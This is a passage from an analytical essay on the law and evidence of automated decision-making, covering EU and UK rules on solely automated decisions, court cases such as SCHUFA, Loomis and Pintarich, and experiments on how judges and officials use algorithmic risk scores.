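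Even 98% does not prove that the bank relied on the score. Employees who had never seen the score might refuse the same people because the bank's own files record the same missed payments. The EU court did not have to consider this possibility because it takes the facts from the national court, and the Wiesbaden court had already written in its question that the bank "draws strongly" on the score.

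The data protection lawyers Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, call the premise questionable. In their experience, credit agencies' contracts typically require lenders to consider other factors too. They conclude that the ruling does not apply where the score is one of several factors and does not settle the matter, and they think that extending it to predictive AI tools in general would be an overstatement. Their reading of the holding is fair, but a contract clause is weak evidence of what loan officers do, because it records only the lender's formal authority, which nobody disputed.

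Genicot welcomes the ruling but sees a practical difficulty. The same score can count as a decision if a bank relies on it alone, but only as information if another bank weighs it with other evidence. A credit agency must tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, so it would need to know by then how each client will use the score. One solution he suggests is to treat every credit agency score as a decision. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how others use the scores.

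The same difficulty arises when one public body produces a score and another acts on it. For example, a central agency might score benefit claims for fraud, and one local office might stop payment on every high score while another phones the claimant first. The score may then count as the decision at the first office but only as advice at the second.

### What the person is entitled to know

In a later Austrian case, the court explained what the information must contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that her credit standing was insufficient. Her score was good, however, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court had already issued a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information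 about the logic involved. The court that had to enforce this decision did not know what Dun & Bradstreet should hand over.

The EU court ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. It may be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

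In a benefits office, such an explanation might be that the system flagged a claim because the claimant had moved three times in a year, and would not have flagged it after two moves. The claimant can check this against her own records and object if one of the moves never happened. But she does not learn from it whether frequent moves are a good reason to suspect anyone.

Companies can no longer refuse to explain just by citing trade secrets, as SCHUFA had done with OQ. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data must give the material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is involved.

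The explanation may still not cover why the customer was refused. Datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes a passage from the judgment in which the information concerns how a company used personal data to obtain "a specific result, such as a credit profile". The credit agency can explain how it arrived at the profile, but it may not know the threshold at which the phone company refuses customers. For a customer with a good score, the explanation lacked that threshold.

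### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority applied Article 22 to Uber's automated deactivation of drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, and fined the company €824,990,000. According to the authority, no one reviewed the automated output before it affected a driver. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

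Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers they flagged for suspected fraud. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, these included drivers who had supposedly taken detours to inflate fares or accepted trips they did not intend to complete. The Dutch regulator found that Uber had also automatically deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently. These drivers lost their income from Uber while deactivated. The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation.

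Uber disputes some of the facts and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It told the Associated Press (2026) that the authority had examined policies Uber dropped years ago, and that Uber's current safeguards include human reviews and a right of appeal. It also argued that few drivers were affected, since 126 in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, so it is not the total number affected.

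According to the European Data Protection Board's summary of 8 October 2026, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has appealed and no court has yet given a final ruling.

Published accounts of the finding differ on a point that could matter in the appeal. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated in the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The law firm Hunton summarises the finding as a lack of meaningful human involvement. If the authority found that nobody took part, Uber can answer with records of staff who reviewed deactivations. If it found that staff took part but had no real influence, Uber would have to show what they did and how often they changed the result. A public body whose officials sign every file is more likely to face the second kind of challenge, and the Uber case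 so far offers little guidance on it.

In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. The three exceptions would remain, but a company could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the same decision. This would help lenders more than public bodies, which rely mainly on the exception for decisions authorised by law. The proposal takes effect only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt it. The EU AI Act's separate duties of human oversight do not replace Article 22.

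### The British definition

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing whether there was meaningful involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act puts the idea behind the European guidelines into statute but omits their requirements of authority, competence and relevant data.

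The Act also makes automation easier. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. She notes that the new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. According to Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked*, the old prohibition now covers only significant decisions that involve sensitive data. For other significant decisions, an organisation must inform people, let them make representations, and allow them to obtain human intervention and contest the result.

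In most cases, then, a person has to review the file only after the decision, and only if the affected individual asks. Huq objects that education and wealth predict appeals better than merit does, and that objection would apply with some force to these requests.

The Secretary of State may also make regulations specifying cases in which there is, or is not, meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to declare that token review does not count as meaningful involvement, or that a brief check is enough.

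Parallel rules for police and other law enforcement bodies appear in the Data Protection Act under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). They define a solely automated decision in the same way, but a legal effect counts only if it is adverse. Law enforcement bodies can withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as to avoid obstructing an inquiry. The Northern Irish business guide *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* explains that they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

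The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) consulted on draft guidance to the new rules between 31 March and 29 May 2026. According to Wiggin's *Automated decision-making*, the draft gives "decision" a broad meaning that includes outcomes as well as conclusions. The ICO's accompanying draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

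The ICO has also looked at recruitment. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that many employers told the ICO their software only supported human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement. Although this finding concerns employers and not public officials, it shows why a regulator should not simply accept an organisation's own description of its procedure.

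### A risk score at sentencing

American courts have considered risk scores under the constitutional guarantee of due process. The leading case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included results from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment that rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the assessment when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

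Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of the ratings because the company kept its method secret, and that data about groups could not justify an individual sentence. The court upheld the sentence but barred judges from using such scores to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely remain in the community, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

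These limits leave the score's role somewhat uncertain. A judge may consult it when setting the conditions of supervision or looking for low-risk offenders to keep out of prison. But keeping an offender out of prison is a decision about incarceration, and it is hard to see how a score can inform that decision without helping to determine it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote separately that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS was a problem in the case.

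The German and American cases both depended on whether a score determined the result, but the courts used different evidence. In the SCHUFA case, the court considered how lenders generally responded to low scores. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered one judge's reasons and accepted his statement, made after the sentencing, that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Requiring judges to give reasons independent of a score lets a higher court check those reasons, but it can't tell whether the judge would have found them convincing if he had not seen the score first.

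### A letter that nobody decided to send

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the absence of human thought counted against the taxpayer. Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office tax and interest. He received a letter in a deputy commissioner's name offering to settle for a lump sum of about A$839,000, which according to the letter included the interest. He paid, but the office then told him that he still owed interest. An officer had entered information into a computer template for bulk letters, which produced a letter with terms the officer had not intended.

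Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court found for the tax office. In their view, a decision normally requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but nobody had reached the conclusion it expressed, so the office had not decided to give up the interest and was not bound.

Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision must change as technology changes how agencies decide, and that some or all of the process can now happen without human mental input. He was also concerned that an agency could disown what any reasonable recipient would take to be its decision by citing what an official had or had not thought.

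Kerr's view is better suited to automated government. If the majority's test applied without qualification to a fully automated system, none of the system's outputs would be decisions, and a person seeking judicial review might have nothing to challenge. The person could lose existing safeguards because no human had considered the case, whereas Article 22 adds safeguards in that situation.

The case may not extend that far, because it concerned a mistake with a template. A later court could distinguish it from a case about a system that an agency deliberately set up to make decisions. Parliament can also solve the problem by statute. Australia's Migration Act, for example, treats certain decisions made by computer as decisions of the minister.

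### Discretion and full automation in Germany

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an agency to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits this and the case involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An agency has discretion when it may choose what to do once the facts are clear, as when it can order the demolition of an illegal building but does not have to. It has a margin of assessment when courts largely defer to its judgment on whether a standard is met, as with an examiner's evaluation of a candidate.

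This rule is easier to apply in advance than the SCHUFA test, because a lawyer can read the statute before anyone installs the software. A fixed fee may qualify for full automation, unlike a demolition order. The Act also partly addresses unforeseen excuses, such as a hospital stay that caused someone to miss a court date. An agency that uses automatic means must consider relevant facts the person states that the automatic procedure would not pick up.

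Section 35a is weak because it restricts only acts that are "entirely" automated. An agency may use software in a discretionary case as long as an official issues the act, even if she has no real influence on it. The section would not have applied to the Dutch grants office, because officials there could accept or reject the computer's proposal, though they could do little else. Separate German provisions on tax and social benefits are more permissive, allowing full automation unless something about the case calls for an official to deal with it.

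Applying all these tests to the same facts makes their differences clearer. Suppose a housing office uses software to score subsidy claims for fraud risk. An official has discretion to suspend payment, spends two minutes on each file, and suspends 98 of every 100 high-scoring claims.

| Approach | What a court would examine | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 after SCHUFA | How strongly the suspensions depend on the score | The score itself may be the decision, and needs statutory authority and safeguards |
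| British definition | Whether two minutes of review is meaningful involvement | If it is not, the claimant gets the safeguards for automated decisions |
| *Loomis*, if extended to benefits | Whether the official gave independent reasons | The suspension stands if she did |
| *Pintarich* majority | Whether she reached a conclusion and expressed it | There is a decision, which the claimant can challenge |
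| Section 35a | Whether the process was entirely automatic | The official's part keeps the case outside the section |

Only the European and British tests would require a court to consider whether the official had any real influence, and for both it would need evidence about how the office works.

### Rulings as evidence

Judgments are the best evidence of the standard that courts apply, but poor evidence of how officials usually behave. Few people will pursue a refused loan as OQ did, and more than five years passed between her complaint and the EU court's answer. Those who do sue may have been treated unusually or may be unusually persistent. Courts also do not normally collect statistics. The finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" came without a figure, and no one compared the banks with lenders that had no scores.

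A higher court also cannot test a judge's account of his own reasoning, such as the one in *Loomis*. Researchers could test it only by giving comparable judges the same file, some with the risk score and some without, and comparing the sentences.

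## Experiments on how people use automated advice

Researchers have used simulated cases to compare sentencing with and without a risk assessment. In one experiment, 340 judges sentenced an imaginary defendant, and some of them had a risk assessment in the file. Green and Chen (2021) report in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that the assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. In an earlier experiment with 83 law students, a risk assessment lengthened the sentence of a high-risk defendant and shortened that of a low-risk one.

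Neither experiment shows how the assessment had its effect. A judge who sees a high score may raise her estimate of the danger. She may also start to care more about danger relative to everything else. In the bail formula, the first effect changes *p*, as intended, and the second changes the threshold, *D* / (*D* + *R*), which the software was not meant to do. Two larger experiments with members of the public help to separate these effects.

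### How far a score moves an estimate

For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either the profiles alone or the profiles with a risk score. The score came from a model they had built to resemble those used in American courts, and the model's area under the curve was 0.67. All the defendants had been released, so the outcomes were known.

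Participants earned a bonus for accuracy. The reward for each estimate was

1 − (estimate − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested and 0 otherwise. Someone who answers 50% every time earns 0.75 whatever happens.

| | Profile only | Profile and score | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positive rate at a 50% threshold | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

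The score helped, but 64.1% of the people who saw it earned less over their 25 defendants than they would have by copying it, while 23.7% earned more. Participants also showed little skill. In the full set of records, 29.8% of defendants missed court or were arrested. If the rate was the same among defendants in the experiment, a person who answered 30% for everyone would have earned about 0.791, slightly more than the average participant who saw the score.

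Green and Chen measured the score's influence on the estimate for each defendant as

*I* = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*),

where *c* is the average estimate of people without the score, *t* the average of people with it and *r* the score itself. An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score and 1 means that they adopted it. The average was 0.61. If people without the score put a defendant's risk at 40% and the score is 20%, an influence of 0.61 brings the estimate down to about 28%.

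Moving towards the score was sensible and does not amount to automation bias, because the score was more accurate than the participants, who had hardly any facts that the model lacked and so had little evidence that a given score was wrong. They had difficulty knowing when to move away from it. The more confident they were, the worse they did, and their ratings of the score's accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on the defendants they saw. They did have a fair idea of how much it had influenced them.

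The score's influence also depended on the defendant's race, which the profiles mentioned but the model did not use. When the score was lower than people's unaided estimate, it lowered participants' estimates about equally for Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants also went above the score in 30% of their estimates for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants.

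These gaps have more than one cause. Once Green and Chen controlled for other characteristics, race was not significantly related to participants' departures from the score. Participants were reacting to prior arrests, convictions and missed court dates. The model had already counted these, and Black defendants in the data had more of them on average. Someone who raises a score because of a long record counts the record twice, which an official could easily do in good faith. But race remained significant in the other analysis, which measured how strongly a high score raised participants' estimates.

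### From an estimate to a decision

The second experiment, with 2,140 participants, tested whether a score also changes how people act on an estimate of risk. About half the participants dealt with bail and the rest with government loans for home improvements, where officials must weigh the risk of default against the aim of helping people on low incomes. As before, only some participants saw a score. Three-quarters of the participants made decisions about 30 people each, and the other quarter estimated the risk for 40 people each.

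Green and Chen separated the task of estimating risk from the task of making a decision because estimating a risk makes a person think about it, which could affect her decision whether or not she sees a score. They therefore used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant, calculated separately with and without the score, as a stand-in for what the people making the decisions believed.

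In the bail cases, the fitted curves for the logarithm of the odds of detention were

without the score: −2.74 + 0.60*r*

with the score: −3.88 + 0.87*r*,

where *r* is perceived risk in units of ten percentage points. The lines cross at a risk of about 42%. Below that, people who saw the score detained fewer defendants than others did at the same perceived risk, and above it they detained more. At a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of detention fell by 6.3 percentage points, and at 60% it rose by 8.7. The point at which participants were equally likely to detain and release hardly moved, from about 46% to 45%.

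Participants with the score therefore followed risk more closely without becoming harsher overall. This might be an improvement if bail should depend on risk alone, but Green and Chen object that bail also has to protect liberty and a defendant's ability to prepare a defence, and that giving more weight to risk is a policy change no legislature has approved. In their simulations, the change in weighting reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the gap between them from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

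In the loan experiment, the score lowered participants' average estimate of the risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3% and made the estimates more accurate. One would expect lower estimates to lead to fewer refusals, but participants refused 22.1% of applicants without the score and 23.1% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Green and Chen conclude that the score also made participants more averse to risk, which cancelled the benefit of better estimates. At a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of refusal was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it. They estimate that refusals would have fallen to 14.9% if the score had changed only the estimates, but the greater aversion to risk brought them back up to 23.2%.

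The people who made decisions may instead have given the score less attention, because only those who made estimates earned a bonus for accuracy. They would then have gone on believing that applicants were fairly risky, and refused about as many as before. Refusals tended to fall more for applicants whose estimated risk had fallen more, so they did not ignore the score altogether. But partial neglect is hard to distinguish from extra caution in this design. The size of the shift in the loan cases is therefore less certain than the fact that better estimates did not lead to more loans.

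Participants did not seem to notice any of this. Those who had seen a score later expressed less support for basing decisions on risk, although their own decisions had followed risk more closely. People can apparently tell roughly how far a score moved their estimate, but even a sincere statement like the sentencing judge's in *Loomis* is weak evidence of how a score affected the weight someone gave to risk.

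### When the advice is wrong

The value of having an official review automated advice depends mostly on what she does with bad advice, since following good advice does no harm. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this online with 292 people. Participants chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from another participant. Some had to accept the recommendation they chose, and others could adjust it.

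Participants preferred the algorithm to an equally accurate human 66% of the time, and being able to adjust the result raised that share by 7 percentage points. They then followed the algorithm's recommendations more closely than those of a human. They were less likely to intervene with the least accurate recommendations, and the final decisions were less accurate when people could make changes.

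Part of the explanation may be that an error is hard to recognise without the facts behind it. In a blog post on the study, Sele and Chugunova say that the balance between wider use and lower accuracy probably depends on how reliable the system is, how expert the monitor is, and whether the monitor can see and process the data the algorithm used. A benefits officer who had the claimant's payslips and time to read them could catch an error that an online participant had no means of seeing.

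The timing of advice also matters. In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants with help from what they believed was an AI system. Some received this help before making their own judgment and others afterwards. Incorrect help made their judgments worse, particularly when it came first.

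Professional experience may not be enough to prevent this. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. One version of the system discriminated, and another was designed to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory version as the fair one, so their oversight did not remove the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair version showed less gender bias, although the participants' own biases still affected them. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system. Training professionals to spot discrimination might do little if they notice it but do not think correcting it is their job.

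### Advice that fits a belief

Automation bias and selective adherence can be hard to tell apart. An official who accepts a wrong output may do so because a computer produced it or because she already believed it. Researchers in the Netherlands ran three survey experiments to separate the two. Participants read a file on a teacher's performance, which included a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others.

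In the first experiment, the 605 participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found neither a greater willingness to follow the algorithm nor this selective adherence to predictions that matched a stereotype.

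The Dutch comparison tested whether people defer more to a computer than to human experts, and found no evidence of this automation bias. People could still give too little weight to evidence that contradicts the advice, whether the advice comes from a computer or a person. If an official trusts a bad prediction and stops a claimant's payments, the harm to the claimant is much the same in either case.

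The civil servants' result has at least two possible explanations. Officials may be less prone to selective adherence than the public, or they may have been unusually careful because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, was still recent when they were surveyed. The researchers favoured the second explanation. If they were right, officials could become less careful as the scandal recedes. Repeating the experiment some years later would help show which explanation is right.

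Selective adherence resembles the pattern in the 2019 bail experiment, where a high score raised estimates more for Black defendants. Both results are a problem for any plan to reduce bias by giving officials a neutral score. Even if the score treats two groups alike, officials may accept it more readily when it is unfavorable to one of them, and an audit of the software alone would not detect this.

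### Time pressure and thinking first

None of these experiments varied the time available, but many participants were quick. In the 2019 bail study, half the participants finished within 12 minutes, including the instructions and two surveys, so they spent less than half a minute on each defendant. This is faster than many hearings in the busy court that Lipsky described. Because the participants set this pace themselves, their results cannot show what would happen if someone else imposed it.

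More time should help an official who has not had time to read the file. An official who has read it may still start from the automated output and adjust too little away from it, which psychologists call anchoring. Extra time helps her only if she uses it to question the output rather than to look for reasons to accept it.

Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether giving people more time weakens anchoring. Participants predicted students' results with the help of an AI model, and those with more time were less likely to keep its wrong predictions. In a second experiment, the researchers gave people more time when the model was less confident and explained this to them. Joint human-AI performance improved when the model had low confidence and was wrong.

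This suggests that an agency could get more from the same hours by dividing them unevenly. An official with 100 files and 500 minutes could spend five minutes on each file, or two minutes on each of 80 files and 17 minutes on each of the 20 with the lowest confidence scores. The uneven split is better if the system errs mostly on files with low scores, but worse if the serious errors are in files with high scores, as they might be when the system has matched a claimant to someone else's criminal record.

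In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) gave participants logic puzzles with different kinds of AI assistance, with and without time pressure. Time pressure changed how people used the assistance and which kinds helped most. People who tended to accept wrong advice also used the various kinds differently from people who did not. Requiring a minimum time for each file would therefore probably help some officials more than others, and an office would have to test them to find out which.

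Another approach is to control when an official sees the output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt quick acceptance of a system's advice. In their experiment with 199 participants, some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Participants under these conditions accepted wrong advice less often than those who simply received a recommendation with an explanation.

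Participants liked the most effective designs least. In an office, staff who find a step annoying can type a placeholder to get past it, and the log will then record an independent judgment even though nobody made one. The designs also helped mainly participants who enjoy effortful thinking, so they may do least for the officials who most need them.

Deciding first also does not guarantee accuracy, because an independent judgment protects against bad advice only to the extent that the judgment is good. In the 2019 bail experiment, 58 of the 156 participants who described their method said they formed their own view before considering the score, and 79 said they started from the score. Both groups earned an average reward of 0.79. The ten who said they followed the score earned 0.81. Participants chose their own methods, so this comparison is weak, but it fits the rest of the evidence.

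### Why the results differ

Green, who surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, concludes that the vast majority of research finds that people cannot reliably provide that oversight. Most of the experiments above support him. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that risk assessments have had at most modest effects on actual judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions, and a large experiment with university admissions officers found that the particular score they saw had almost no effect.

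In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether algorithmic scores affected admissions decisions at a selective American university during the 2021–22 cycle. They built two models of similar accuracy from slightly different past data, because deliberately lowering some applicants' scores would have been unethical. The models placed over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. Applicants whose officers saw the more favourable score were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted, even when the two scores were far apart.

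This result is good evidence that an arbitrary feature of a model need not decide a person's case. It does not show that the officers could spot a bad score, because the researchers did not measure whether any decision was correct, and an officer who ignored every score would produce the same result. Every application also carried a score, so comparing two scores could not show whether the presence of scores made all the officers think more about grades and less about essays.

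The difference may be due to the information people had as well as their expertise. The admissions officers were trained, unlike the bail participants, but they also had essays, recommendation letters and information about each applicant's background, while the bail participants had little beyond what the model had used. A score naturally counts for less among many other documents. The Joint Research Centre's professionals had experience of similar decisions and still followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one, which suggests that experience alone does not explain the difference. An experiment could separate the effects of expertise and information by giving professionals and members of the public both sparse and detailed files.

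Green and Chen cite research showing that judges are prone to many of the same cognitive and racial biases as other people, and that financial professionals show some biases more strongly than the public does. They also cite a study that found experts made worse use of algorithmic forecasts than laypeople did. An expert who trusts her own judgment may ignore good advice, which lowers her rate of agreement with the algorithm, while a novice who does not trust hers may accept bad advice, which raises it.

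The stakes also differ. An online participant who wrongly detains an imaginary defendant loses a few cents at most. An official may examine a file more carefully because the decision affects a real person. But the official may also follow the output because it would be hard to defend departing from it if the decision turned out badly. The experiments give no reason to assume that the first effect is stronger.

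Knowledge of the error rate also matters, though perhaps less than one would hope. Green and Chen note earlier findings that people are less forgiving of an algorithm's mistakes than of a person's, so visible errors can make them abandon a system that is still more accurate than they are. An official who knows that one output in ten is wrong still doesn't know which outputs are wrong. If she has 100 files with two possible results each and reverses 20 outputs more or less at random, she will correct about two errors and create about 18. The average error rate helps her judge how reliable the system is overall, but only information about the individual file can help her choose which outputs to override.

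### What a short case description leaves out

Most of these studies used vignettes, short written cases that give everyone the same facts, so researchers can attribute differences in decisions to the score. However, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that experiments simplify the information real judges face. Vignettes leave out courtroom cues such as remorse, so they cannot show how well judges use them.

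A vignette also cannot reproduce a caseload. The bail participants assessed 25 to 40 people, while a benefits officer may see similar outputs every working day for years. The officer may learn where the system fails, or may stop checking its outputs because they are nearly always right. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a set of 30 cases will contain fewer than one error on average, so researchers who want to study errors usually have to include more of them than an official would see. Participants who have just seen several bad recommendations may be more alert than an official who has not seen one for a month.

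Researchers also remove inattentive participants. Green and Chen recruited 2,685 people for their second experiment and analysed the 2,140 who finished it and passed the checks on attention and comprehension. This reduces noise in the measurements, but an agency's results include the decisions its officials make when tired. Participants also had no supervisor with targets, no colleague to consult and no claimant who might complain.

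The bail experiments also left out defendants whom judges had considered too dangerous or unreliable to release. This group may include many of the defendants about whom a judge and a score would disagree. A court therefore cannot infer from accuracy among released defendants how people would use the score on all defendants.

Green and Chen accept that data on professionals using a tool in practice would be better evidence, but they want agencies to run experiments of this kind before adopting a tool, first with laypeople and then with experts. By the time a problem appears in records from real cases, the tool has already affected the people in them.

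## Studies of judges and child-protection staff who use risk scores

Researchers have also studied whether officials follow risk scores in real cases, and whether they are right when they depart from them. How often officials depart from a score does not show whether their departures make decisions better or worse. Comparing decisions made with and without the score can show whether officials follow it. Judging whether they were right to depart from it is harder, because nobody sees how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

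### The Dane County trial

The clearest evidence on the first question comes from a randomised trial of the PSA, the nine-factor pretrial instrument, in Dane County, Wisconsin (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). A clerk numbered each case as it arrived, and court staff gave the judge a printout only for even-numbered cases. The printout showed the defendant's scores, the age and criminal record used to calculate them, and a recommendation. Prosecutors did not know which number came next, so they could not steer a case into either group.

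The PSA rates the risk of missing court and the risk of new crime on six-point scales, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. Further rules combine these scores with other factors, such as the county's resources, to produce a recommendation, which the judge was free to ignore. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes added information about the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

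The judge chose between a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return, and cash bail, which requires a deposit before release. Cash bail does not always lead to detention, because some defendants pay it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial, and compares the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations in both groups.

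| | Judge without the printout | Judge with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| PSA recommended cash, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The printout hardly changed how often the judge required cash bail (25.2% of cases without it and 25.6% with it), but it slightly changed who had to pay. The judge's decisions agreed with the PSA in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it. This difference of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

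The judge and the PSA agreed in almost 70% of the cases in which the judge never saw the recommendation, presumably because both considered factors such as a long criminal record. With the printout, they agreed in 75.5% of cases, a net difference of about one decision in eighteen. The 75.5% alone could easily give the impression that the score determined most decisions. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that the judge rejected the recommendations in 30% of cases, but that figure matches the group without the printout, in which the judge had no recommendation to reject. With the printout, the judge departed from the PSA in 24.5% of cases.

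The effect may have differed between women and men. In Imai and colleagues' counts, 79% of women received a signature bond without the printout and 84% with it, compared with 74% and 72% of men. Only 400 of the defendants were women, and they call this evidence of a difference suggestive. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

These results all come from one judge's cases, according to the Harvard Gazette. The same judge handled the cases with a PSA printout and those without. After a few hundred printouts, the judge might have learned roughly how the PSA rates people and used this in the cases without a printout, which would make the measured effect too small. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that earlier cases did not influence later ones, and they include only first arrests to make this more plausible. Imai and colleagues checked the data and found support for the assumption.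 Still, including only first arrests guards better against the judge remembering a particular defendant than against the judge learning a general rule.

The other large randomised study of experts at work is the admissions experiment, in which officers saw a score from one of two models for each applicant. Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, the more favourable score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points. Lee and colleagues say their data rule out effects larger than roughly one point. But an effect of one point, which the data don't rule out, would still matter to applicants, because the university admitted only about 4% of them and one point would raise an applicant's chance by about a quarter.

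### When the outcome is missing

To find out whether the PSA improved the judge's decisions, researchers need to know what each defendant would have done on a signature bond. They can't observe this for defendants who had to post cash. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the decisions determine which cases have a known outcome.

Judges respond to some facts that nobody records, so detained defendants may differ from released ones with the same recorded facts. Suppose a judge detains a man because he threatens a witness in the courtroom. He is probably more dangerous than released men with the same criminal record. If a researcher assumes he would have behaved like them, the judge's good decision will look like a mistake.

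Random assignment solves part of the problem. A false negative occurs here when the judge grants a signature bond and the defendant reoffends. A false positive occurs when the judge requires cash from someone who would not have reoffended on a signature bond. False negatives show up in the records, but false positives do not. Let *s* be the share of all defendants who would not reoffend on a signature bond. Some of them receive one, and these are the true negatives, which are also on record. The rest are the false positives, so

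false positives = *s* − true negatives.

Nobody knows *s*. But because of the random assignment, it should be the same in both groups apart from chance, and it drops out when one group's equation is subtracted from the other's:

change in false positives = true negatives without the score − true negatives with it.

In Imai and colleagues' counts for new crime, true negatives were 52.4% of cases without the printout and 53.1% with it, so false positives fell by about 0.7 percentage points. False negatives fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. The judge's overall error rate was about 1.7 points lower with the printout. For missed court dates, the same calculation gives an error rate about 0.8 points higher with the printout. Each group had fewer than a thousand cases, so chance could easily produce differences of this size.

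Ben-Michael and colleagues refine the calculation by adjusting for defendants' characteristics. They find no significant improvement for missed court dates, new crime or new violent crime, though they could have missed a small one. They also analyze separately the cases where the PSA recommended cash and the cases where it recommended a signature bond. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge significantly better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

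### The score on its own

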